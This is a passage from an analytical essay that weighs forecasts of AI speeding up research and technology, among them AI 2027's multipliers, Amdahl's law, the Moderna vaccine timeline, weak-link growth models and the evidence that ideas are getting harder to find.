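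Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate how long each step would take if people had to do all the work with a fixed supply of chips. Going from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher would probably take about four years, though they give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher. The next two steps would take 19 years and 95 years. In the forecast, these 118 years of human work take thirteen months, from March 2027 to April 2028. Adding up middle estimates is crude, but the total implies an average multiplier of about 110.

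The ranges around these estimates are very wide. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% chance that people would need between 2.4 years and a million years. The upper figure reflects how hard superintelligence might be to build. Nobody claims that a million years of progress would take only hours, and even at the full multiplier of 2,000 it would take 500 years. That is why their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

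Better algorithms are also only part of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI's scaling since 2020 to them, so with computing power fixed, making algorithmic progress ten times faster makes overall AI progress about five times faster. By that rule, OpenBrain's 25-fold algorithmic speedup becomes about 12-fold overall, and the 2,000-fold speedup becomes 1,000-fold.

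| Forecast | What it multiplies | Factor | Period | Main assumption | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Growth of the world economy | About 60 to 250 | A new era, perhaps within a century | The next jump in growth will resemble the last two | He calls the evidence weak |
| Amodei | Progress in biology and medicine | About 10 | 5 to 10 years, once powerful AI exists | More talent would bring many more breakthroughs | No probability given |
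| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technological progress in general | 10 | A decade | AI matches human research effort and then keeps growing fast | Plausible but not overwhelmingly likely, in one author's view |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI progress | More than 3, or more than 10 | Less than a year | AI has automated AI research, and the supply of chips is fixed | About 60% for more than 3, and 20% for more than 10 |
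| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Progress in AI algorithms | 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, by stage | March 2027 to April 2028 | A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, with no extra computing power for training | 80% range for superintelligence from June 2027 to after 2100 |

The largest speedup in the table is for the narrowest quantity, progress in AI algorithms. The only row about technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's, gives a factor of ten.

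### One month of research in AI 2027

In the scenario's figures for autumn 2027, speed of thought, research effort and progress differ widely. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its superhuman AI researcher at about 50 times human speed. By October it runs 330,000 at 57 times. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calculated that the October workforce puts in about 1.6 million researcher-years of effort in a month (330,000 × 57 ÷ 12). A team of a hundred people would need 16,000 years to put in the same effort.

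Kokotajlo and colleagues give a multiplier of about 50 for algorithmic progress in September, when the workforce is only slightly smaller than in October. At that rate, October's 1.6 million researcher-years would produce only about four years of progress, or five if the multiplier were 60.

One of the scenario's authors has estimated that people now put hundreds or perhaps low thousands of researcher-years into frontier AI research each year. If the true figure is a thousand, OpenBrain's October workforce, which does nearly 19 million researcher-years of work in a calendar year, raises research effort about 19,000-fold. This increase makes the company's progress roughly fifty times as fast.

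In September the 300,000 copies think 50 times as fast as people, and progress is also 50 times as fast. The second figure doesn't follow from the first, because the number of copies matters as well as their speed. The scenario limits the speedup to about 50 times because OpenBrain lacks the computing power to run all the experiments its researchers would like. However many years of thinking they fit into a month, they get only one month's use of the company's chips.

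Working in parallel also wastes effort. The same author suggested, as an illustration, that 330,000 researchers side by side might achieve no more than a hundred researchers each working fifty times as fast. Multiplied by the speedup of 57, that would make October's work worth about 240 years from a team of a hundred, compared with 16,000 years by Byrnes's straightforward count. The result depends heavily on how much effort is lost, which nobody has measured at anything like this scale.

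Byrnes did his calculation because he thought the scenario was too slow, and he couldn't see what so many researcher-years would be for. He thinks large language models will not lead to superintelligence but some later approach will. Once that approach can do anything important, he expects it to need perhaps dozens or hundreds more researcher-years to reach superintelligence. OpenBrain's workforce would do 300 researcher-years of work in about eight minutes. Byrnes acknowledged that training a new system would take longer, and he gave no argument at the time for his estimate of the researcher-years needed.

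The scenario's author replied that the gap must take at least thousands of researcher-years to close, and probably far more, because discoveries get harder, experiments need chips and parallel work is inefficient. He put a takeoff as fast as Byrnes's at around the 95th percentile of what he considered possible. He and Byrnes agreed on how much effort the scenario involves but disagreed about how much a given advance requires, which can't be settled by multiplying the number of copies by their speed.

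### The revision of November 2026

The title of *AI 2027* led many readers to think its authors were sure of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the original model and put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it forecast less help from AI before that point. A few months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

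The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 after all, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up the company's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

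Lifland and colleagues tried several methods to turn the 1.7 into a date. A straight-line extension of the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to investigate) gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which each improvement can speed up the next, gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures in which the speedup has reached 1.7 by now. The date moves later if they also require a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because that rules out many of the futures with the steepest growth.

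The revision mainly changes when these systems are expected to arrive. A present speedup of 1.7 is reasonable evidence that AI has begun to help with AI research, but it is far from 25, let alone 2,000. To get from 1.7 to those figures, Lifland and colleagues still need their model's assumptions about how much each improvement helps with the next. The same model had just failed to predict the present speedup, and they say they reached no firm conclusion about why.

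The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected more strongly, although he had earlier endorsed METR's findings. He pointed out that in the model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field is one more milestone of AI research. Many people who expect slower progress reject that assumption. They think that AI companies would first have to collect data in other fields, and that brilliance at AI research wouldn't speed this up much. We can't judge whether they are wrong from evidence that AI research has sped up inside an AI company. If they are right, the multiplier for AI algorithms could reach 25 without bringing MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of general technological progress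 much closer.

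## The objection from experiments, construction and other slow steps

To develop a new technology, somebody has to run experiments, build equipment, wait for results and persuade other people to use the product. If those steps stay as slow as they are now, a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person will spend nearly all its time waiting for them to finish.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this objection in 2008 in *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which a new AI has its first nanotechnology within days. Kelly accepted that a smarter-than-human AI might well exist by 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after it appeared.

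Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the body functions just by reading everything scientists have published, because many of the necessary facts aren't there. Researchers have to get them from living things, and that takes days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He considered the reply that a machine could simulate a cell instead of growing one. He expected people to build fast simulations, but said they would still have to check them against real cells, which live at their own pace.

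Kelly overstates his point about physicists, as Einstein's use of old observations of Mercury shows. AlphaFold is a mixed case. It learned from existing data, but experimenters had spent half a century collecting them. Kelly also gives no numbers. He hoped AI would speed up discovery significantly, and his essay doesn't rule out a factor of ten or a hundred. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions his objection and lists, as a question for further research, what would limit progress if thinking were much faster.

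### Five limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei treats intelligence as an input to production, like labour or land. More of it helps only until another input runs short. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots.

Amodei lists five limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few accelerator results to choose among their many theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws and habits, and Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts. Finally, physical laws limit, for example, how fast signals can travel and how little energy computation can use.

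Some of these limits would last much longer than others. A government could, in principle, change its rules on clinical trials in an afternoon. A bigger accelerator would end a shortage of accelerator data, but it could take more than a decade to build. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beams circulated in 2008. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience those 14 years as 14 million. The limit that chaos puts on forecasting is even harder to overcome. If forecast errors grow tenfold every day, measurements a million times as precise extend the forecast by only six days.

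Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually. He doesn't predict a hundredfold speedup in biology, but his reasons depend on how much time AI has. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which would be a speedup of 100 to 200 times, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, which would be a speedup of 100 times.

Amodei can hold both views because experiments take a minimum amount of time. Suppose every important discovery takes three years from idea to result, however clever the researchers are. Ten thousand teams working in parallel would discover nothing in the first two years, and then might discover more in the third than people have in a century. Parallel work produces more results but doesn't produce the first one any sooner, so the average multiplier can be much higher over a decade than over the first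 year. This works only for discoveries that don't depend on one another. Ten discoveries that each depended on the one before would take thirty years. Amodei thinks that many of the big discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because part of the work has to run in sequence. The rule that now carries his name applies to any job in which some steps get faster and others don't:

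S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated steps, s is how many times faster those steps become, and S is the speedup of the whole job. Suppose a ten-day job consists of nine days of thinking and one day in the laboratory, so p is 90%. If thinking becomes a million times faster, the nine days shrink to less than a second. The day in the laboratory remains, so the job still takes a day and S is 10.

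| Share of time accelerated (p) | Slow steps left in each former year of work | Speedup if s = 10 | If s = 100 | If s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 37 days | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.7 days | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |
| 99.9999% | 32 seconds | 10 | 100 | 500,000 |

If thinking takes up 90% of the time a job requires, a mind that runs 100 times as fast as a person finishes the job 9.2 times as fast. A mind that runs a million times as fast finishes it only about 10 times as fast, so most of the benefit of faster thought comes long before the mind is a million times faster.

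A speedup of 500,000 times leaves about 32 seconds for all the slow steps in what used to be a year's work, including every experiment, delivery, repair and signature. Even in a field where people spend 99% of their time thinking, the slow steps take more than three and a half days a year, about 10,000 times as long as the speedup allows.

People dispute the value of p and whether it stays fixed, but not the law itself, which is simple arithmetic. The formula assumes that the fast thinker carries out the same steps as before, but it might choose a different method with fewer slow steps. Also, p is a share of the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another, not of total working hours. If a team spends a year analysing old data while a year-long experiment runs, faster analysis won't finish the project any sooner. No one has a good estimate of p for technology as a whole, so we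 can't work out from the law alone whether the ceiling is ten or a thousand.

### A vaccine in 342 days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a useful case because we know the project's dates, and because the company and the US government did nearly everything they could to save time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's genetic sequence two days later.

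| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine from the genome | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses, testing in animals and preparing a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials in people | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Trial with 30,000 volunteers, up to the application for authorisation | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| Regulator's review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

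People were also thinking in the later stages, as they planned trials, solved manufacturing problems and studied the data, so p was certainly larger than two days in 342. But even if thought accounted for a third of the whole period, removing it entirely would have made the project only 1.5 times as fast.

Much of the rest was waiting. In the large trial, researchers could compare the vaccine with a placebo only after enough volunteers had caught the virus in daily life. The main analysis in November rested on 196 cases. Infecting volunteers deliberately would have been quicker but dangerous. Even then, the vaccine required two doses four weeks apart, and the trial allowed two more weeks for protection to develop. Those six weeks alone would have limited the speedup of the whole project, from genome to authorisation, to about eightfold. A vaccine that worked two weeks after a single dose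 would have raised the limit to 24-fold, whereas a millionfold speedup would have required finishing the project in thirty seconds.

The value of p depends heavily on the starting date. Moderna and its partners could design the vaccine in two days because scientists had already spent years working on related coronaviruses and on ways to package genetic material so that it reaches human cells. Those years included plenty of laboratory work, but faster thinkers might have shortened them considerably, so a breakdown that began in 1990 would give a higher p than this one.

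Amodei uses the COVID vaccines to argue that trials can be fast. He counts nine months to approval and thinks about two would arguably have been enough. In his view, trials are usually slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Greater intelligence would help here, because better drugs are easier to test. As a rule of thumb, doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter, but it doesn't make the drug act faster in each patient.

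Construction can hold up a project just as trials do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent about five-sixths of its nearly two billion dollars at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where factories and reactors made uranium-235 and plutonium. Less than 8% went to research, including the work at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. By early May 1945 the uranium bomb was ready except for its uranium parts, and workers didn't finish the last of them until late July. More physicists, or faster ones, might have found a better way to separate uranium, but once the plants were under construction, they could have done little to finish the bomb sooner.

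### Waiting for computers

The objection also applies to software, even though a programmer needs no patients or furnaces. Programmers find out whether a program works by running it, and it doesn't run faster because the programmer thinks faster. To a mind at a million times human speed, a set of tests that takes ten minutes would feel like a 19-year wait. Each core of a 3-gigahertz processor would seem to that mind to tick 3,000 times a second, while ENIAC, the room-sized computer of 1945, could do 5,000 additions in an ordinary second.

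The hardware that made such a mind possible wouldn't necessarily help, because a chip with one neural network built into its circuits can run that network extremely fast but can't compile a program or simulate a bridge. The fast programmer could avoid some tests by reading its code very carefully, or by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. That works well for a sorting routine but badly for research on AI itself, where people often can't predict what a training method will do until they have tried it. A three-month training run would last 250,000 years for the mind waiting on it, and any shortage of computing power would add to the wait.

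A programmer who spends 5% of the day waiting for the computer can become at most twenty times as productive by thinking faster. That would still transform the software industry, but going much further would also require faster computers, which somebody has to design, manufacture and install.

### Weak links in the economy

In a 2019 chapter, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar argument about whole economies. They treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation, and argued that the tasks machines can't do may hold back growth, however well machines do everything else. They also noted that growth could explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

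Such bottlenecks are called weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though the other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the Challenger example to explain Charles Jones's recent work, and quotes his comparison with computers. The machine on your desk has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but you aren't 100 million times as productive as people were then, and the American economy kept growing at around 2% a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that although computers can invert a matrix (a grid of numbers) very quickly, people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

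This is the best historical evidence against assuming that a millionfold improvement in one input produces a millionfold improvement in the result. Computing improved by far more than a factor of a million, and the growth rate hardly changed. It is weaker evidence about AI that could also decide what to compute, because people still did most of the thinking when they used the computers of the last fifty years.

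Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the argument into a model. Its key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output from some of them still leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs. Output would then rise by a factor of

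(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − s). This is the ceiling in Amdahl's law, except that s is a share of costs rather than a share of time. The two match because the model then adds up tasks the way Amdahl's law adds up hours. Jones and Tonetti's lower value of σ gives a ceiling below Amdahl's.

| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | Gain in output if σ = 0.25 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
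|---|---|---|---|
| All software work, 2% of the economy | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 14% | 50% | 238% |

These one-off gains in output don't measure the rate of technological progress. But the table assumes infinite productivity, so a millionfold increase couldn't produce larger gains. The gains depend very heavily on σ, which is hard to know for changes this large. Estimates of it come from an economy in which machines improve gradually. If some tasks suddenly became free, companies would have a strong reason to reorganise their work around them, and after a few years σ might look higher than it does today.

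In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up the production of ideas, which then brings more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their simulations rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

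So weak links delay an explosion in this model but don't necessarily prevent one. If income becomes infinite, its growth rate must pass through every higher finite rate on the way, including one a million times today's. A sceptic therefore can't cite weak links as proof that growth will never exceed some particular rate. The model isn't a forecast, though, because it contains no limits on energy or materials.

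In the historical part of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, productivity growth in the private business sector through 2023 would have been 87% lower. Most of the growth came from giving machines new kinds of work rather than making them better at the same tasks. By analogy, making thought a million times faster would matter less than automating the manual work that people still do.

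These estimates depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one at various dates. When they halve the resulting rate of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers drops from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The dates and growth rates therefore depend on ChatGPT's answers, although the logic of weak links does not.

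Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to the weight economists give these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) illustrates how wide the gap is. Replying to a version of the paper whose fastest scenario had growth of 13% in 2040, the blogger predicts at least 30% because he expects automation to come sooner. Growth of 30% would be fifteen times the present rate, but a millionfold speedup would be more than 60,000 times greater than that.

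### Ways around the slow steps

People who expect faster progress have several replies, and most are good at the right scale. To see how far these replies hold, suppose engineers need ten rounds of work to perfect an engine. Each round takes twelve months of design and two months of building and testing, so the project lasts 140 months.

| Change, added to those above it | Time to perfect the engine | Speedup |
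|---|---|---|
| None | 140 months | 1 |
| Design takes no time | 20 months | 7 |
| Better theory cuts ten rounds to two | 4 months | 35 |
| Better equipment cuts building and testing to two weeks a round | 4 weeks | About 150 |
| Whatever a millionfold speedup would require | 6 minutes | 1,000,000 |

The numbers are invented, but I don't think more realistic ones would make the last row plausible. Somebody would have six minutes to cast the metal, let it cool, assemble the engine and run it long enough to see whether it wears out.

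Yudkowsky and Soares are right that better theory reduces the number of experiments needed, and it can eliminate most of them. If the engineers needed only one round, and it still took two months, they would finish 70 times as fast as before. Theory can't speed up the work any more than that unless it also eliminates the final test. People might accept an untested engine from a designer whose last thousand engines had all worked, but the designer would first have to build and test those thousand.

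Simulation can replace tests where scientists know the equations and have enough computing power to solve them. Engineers already simulate airflow and electronic circuits before building anything. Biology is much harder to simulate. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built to simulate molecules, covers about a hundred microseconds of molecular motion in a day, so the real molecules move nearly a billion times faster than the simulated ones. Programs such as AlphaFold can skip the simulation, but they depend on past measurements. Simulation could plausibly help speed up some fields ten or a hundred times, but at a million times, the computer running the simulation becomes another slow step.

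Suppose researchers in some field complete one round of experiments a month, and each round depends on the one before. To speed up the field tenfold, they would have to finish each round in three days. A hundredfold speedup would require a round about every seven hours, and a millionfold speedup would require one every 2.6 seconds. Trying a thousand ideas in parallel may reduce the number of rounds, but it won't make any round last 2.6 seconds. Even *E. coli*, a bacterium popular in laboratories partly because it grows quickly, needs about twenty minutes to divide. Running a thousand trials at once also requires a thousand times the equipment and, in medicine, a thousand times the patients.

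*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, includes a more ambitious reply: how could anybody be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around the bottlenecks on Amodei's list? Nobody can be, and Amodei expects AI to get around many of them. This is the right answer to anyone who uses Amdahl's law with today's value of p to claim a permanent limit on the speedup.

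But defenders of a millionfold speedup have more to prove than its critics. They have to show that every slow step will shrink almost to nothing, because any that remains limits the overall speed. Moving from a ceiling of 100 to a speedup of 500,000 means cutting the slow steps in what is now a year's progress from 3.7 days to 32 seconds. Tools fast enough for that would have to resemble Drexler's and Yudkowsky's molecular machines, which don't exist, and today's laboratories would have to build the first of them at today's speed. A tenfold or hundredfold speedup would require much less, and shorter trials, robots that work through the night and a few substitutes for the slowest experiments might be enough.

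Some studies also take a long time because people want to know what happens over a long time, such as whether a treatment is safe for twenty years. Amodei hopes for reliable biological signs of ageing, which could save decades by letting researchers judge a drug early instead of following people until they die. But someone would still have to show that the signs predict how long people live, and Amodei admits that we might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without yet knowing it.

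Mathematics has the fewest slow steps. Mathematicians don't need cells or furnaces, and a mind that could check its own proofs would hardly need to wait for anything. This is the only reply that may hold at a factor of a million without new machines for acting on the physical world, though it still needs hardware that can think that fast. Applying the mathematics would bring back many of the delays. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised their method of encryption in 1977, but it became part of everyday life only when people began shopping on the web in the 1990s. Within pure mathematics, a mind a million times faster than ours could do a century of one person's work in 53 minutes. How much progress that would bring depends on how hard the remaining problems are.

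## The objection from harder discoveries and physical limits

Even if nobody had to wait for experiments, deliveries or approvals, a million years of research might bring far less than a million years of progress, because people usually make the easy discoveries first. J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897 with a glass tube and some magnets. Finding the Higgs boson in 2012 took thousands of physicists and a collider 27 kilometres in circumference. If each year of progress takes more effort than the year before, a fixed amount of effort produces less and less progress. And if there is only so much to discover, progress will eventually stop.

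### The fall in research productivity

The best-known evidence that discoveries get harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). Many models of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at the same percentage rate forever. Bloom and colleagues tested this by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers, a ratio they called research productivity. If the assumption were right, research productivity would stay constant.

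For the American economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth by total factor productivity, which counts both labour and capital as inputs. It estimates research effort by dividing national spending on research and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of educated workers the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the 2000s this number rose 23-fold, while growth slowed by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year.

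The measure is crude because it counts spending on films and music and leaves out foreign researchers, whose ideas Americans also use. Bloom and colleagues argue that reasonable corrections wouldn't change the basic result, and a 41-fold fall leaves a lot of room for error.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at particular products, because a national figure could mislead if researchers have spread out over more and more products. The number of researchers working on each product, and their productivity, might then be constant. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. Among individual companies it fell by around 10% a year on average, though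 this varied widely.

All these figures treat progress as percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions that benchmark. The choice matters a great deal for chips, because each researcher today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, and research productivity falls only because each doubling is much bigger than the last. It matters less for the whole economy. American productivity has grown perhaps three- or fourfold since the 1930s, so even the absolute gain per researcher has fallen roughly tenfold.

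### Thorstad's argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this evidence to argue against an intelligence explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

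Thorstad thinks this kind of growth is so unlikely to begin with that its defenders need excellent evidence, and that showing it to be possible isn't enough. He gives the example of a well-known 1960 model, which projected from past growth that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2026 the world has a little over eight billion people.

He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The fish near the surface are caught first, leaving deeper and warier ones. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

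The drug figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of discovery. Since 1962, American regulators have required companies to prove that a drug works, and a new drug also has to compete with the good, cheap ones already on sale. Some of the extra spending therefore reflects higher standards. But approvals have fallen so much that higher standards may not explain the whole decline.

AI might be better at making discoveries than people are. In the 2022 working version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants that machines would have an advantage because human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute. But he argues that the easy discoveries run out whoever does the research. History supports him to some extent, because researchers' productivity has fallen since the 1930s even though they have acquired computers, electron microscopes and the internet.

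He adds that small losses compound. If each round of self-improvement gets 5% less out of the same effort than the round before, the hundredth round gets less than 1% of what the first did. This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion would go on for very long, but we need an equation to work out how far AI would get before it slowed down.

### A million times the effort

Economists describe how research turns into progress with an idea production function, an equation that gives the growth of technology from research effort and the level already reached. A common form is

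g = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, E is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the effort doubles growth if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is one half. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When technology improves by 1%, the same effort produces about β% less growth.

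Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest a β of about 3 for the American economy. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while total factor productivity rose by about 1.6% or 1.7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of roughly 3.1 if λ is 1.

Now suppose that technology is growing at a rate g0 when AI arrives, and that E^λ suddenly becomes M times as large and stays there. After t calendar years, the number of years of progress is

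ln(1 + β × g0 × M × t) / (β × g0)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses a starting growth rate of 1%, a β of 3.1 and an M of one million.

| Time since the jump | Years of progress so far | Progress multiplier at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8 | 944,000 |
| 1 hour | 49 | 220,000 |
| 1 day | 144 | 11,600 |
| 1 year | 334 | 32 |
| 2 years | 356 | 16 |
| 10 years | 408 | 3.2 |

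For the first minute, progress is almost a million times as fast as before. It slows considerably by the end of the first hour, which produces 49 years of progress instead of the 114 that a steady millionfold speedup would give. The first year brings 334 years of progress and the second only 22. After about 32 years, growth is back to 1% a year, even though the world is still putting a million times its old effort into research.

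A millionfold increase in research effort is also an extremely generous assumption. One machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person adds only about a tenth to the world's research effort, so the increase would take ten million such machines. A further thousandfold increase would add only about 223 years of progress to the first year's total.

Only the product of β and g0 affects the answer. This product is the rate at which research productivity falls with each year of progress, so the same calculation works for the individual fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

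| Field | Fall in research productivity per year of progress | Progress in the first hour | In the first year | In the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, at 1% growth | 3.1% | 49 years | 334 years | 22 years |
| Crop seeds | 5% | 38 years | 216 years | 14 years |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 32 years | 164 years | 10 years |
| Average company | 10% | 25 years | 115 years | 7 years |

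Some of the assumptions behind these numbers favour fast progress. We assume that nobody waits for experiments, so Amdahl's law never applies, that everybody adopts new technology immediately, and that no effort is lost to duplication. If duplication lowered λ to one half, a millionfold increase in effort would make E^λ only a thousand times as large. The first year would then bring 112 years of progress, or around 160 if we also lowered β to keep the equation consistent with history.

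Other assumptions could be too pessimistic. Bloom and colleagues studied a 23-fold rise in research effort, and β might be quite different for a millionfold rise, which is far outside their data. New fields might also make discoveries easier for a while. But even if ideas got harder a hundred times more slowly than they have in the American economy, the first year would bring only about 18,500 years of progress. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 334, but a million years is very hard to reach unless β is practically zero.

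### When AI adds to its own effort

People who expect an intelligence explosion would object that the calculation keeps M constant after the jump. If the researchers are AI systems and some of them work on AI, their results increase the total research effort. M then keeps growing, perhaps fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries.

The returns parameter, r, measures whether the AI workforce's output grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries. It is the number of times that output doubles, with the same number of chips, when the total amount of AI research ever done doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of research takes as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and progress explodes. If r is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and progress gradually slows.

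Computer chips, Bloom and colleagues' best example of ideas getting harder to find, do very well on a similar test. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold. If the engineers had been programs running on those chips, the supply of engineers would have grown far faster than the need for them. These figures give an r of about 5.

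Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts an argument of this kind that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose that AI does the work behind the doubling of computer speed and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and by the end of the fourth year computers are infinitely fast. Nobody believes that computers would become infinitely fast, and Ord points out that chips have also needed more and more capital and that a factory can't produce a new generation within hours.

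Research on AI software doesn't depend on building factories. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) studies this research with the number of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. In the usual equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So he separates two ways AI can get better at research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

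If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit the speed of the whole project, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them and can run no more AI workers than before. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and in the long run the slower one determines the outcome. Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each, and both have to be above 1.

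He estimates efficiency mainly from how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed test score has been falling. Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that an AI system completes half the time. He combines it with the distribution of task lengths in METR's own tests, and estimates that every doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This assumes that an AI system can do every task below a certain length and none above it, which is a simplification because some short research tasks are very hard.

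His central estimates of r are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with enough uncertainty that either could be below 1. The model leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments and doesn't cover a world in which AI does all the research.

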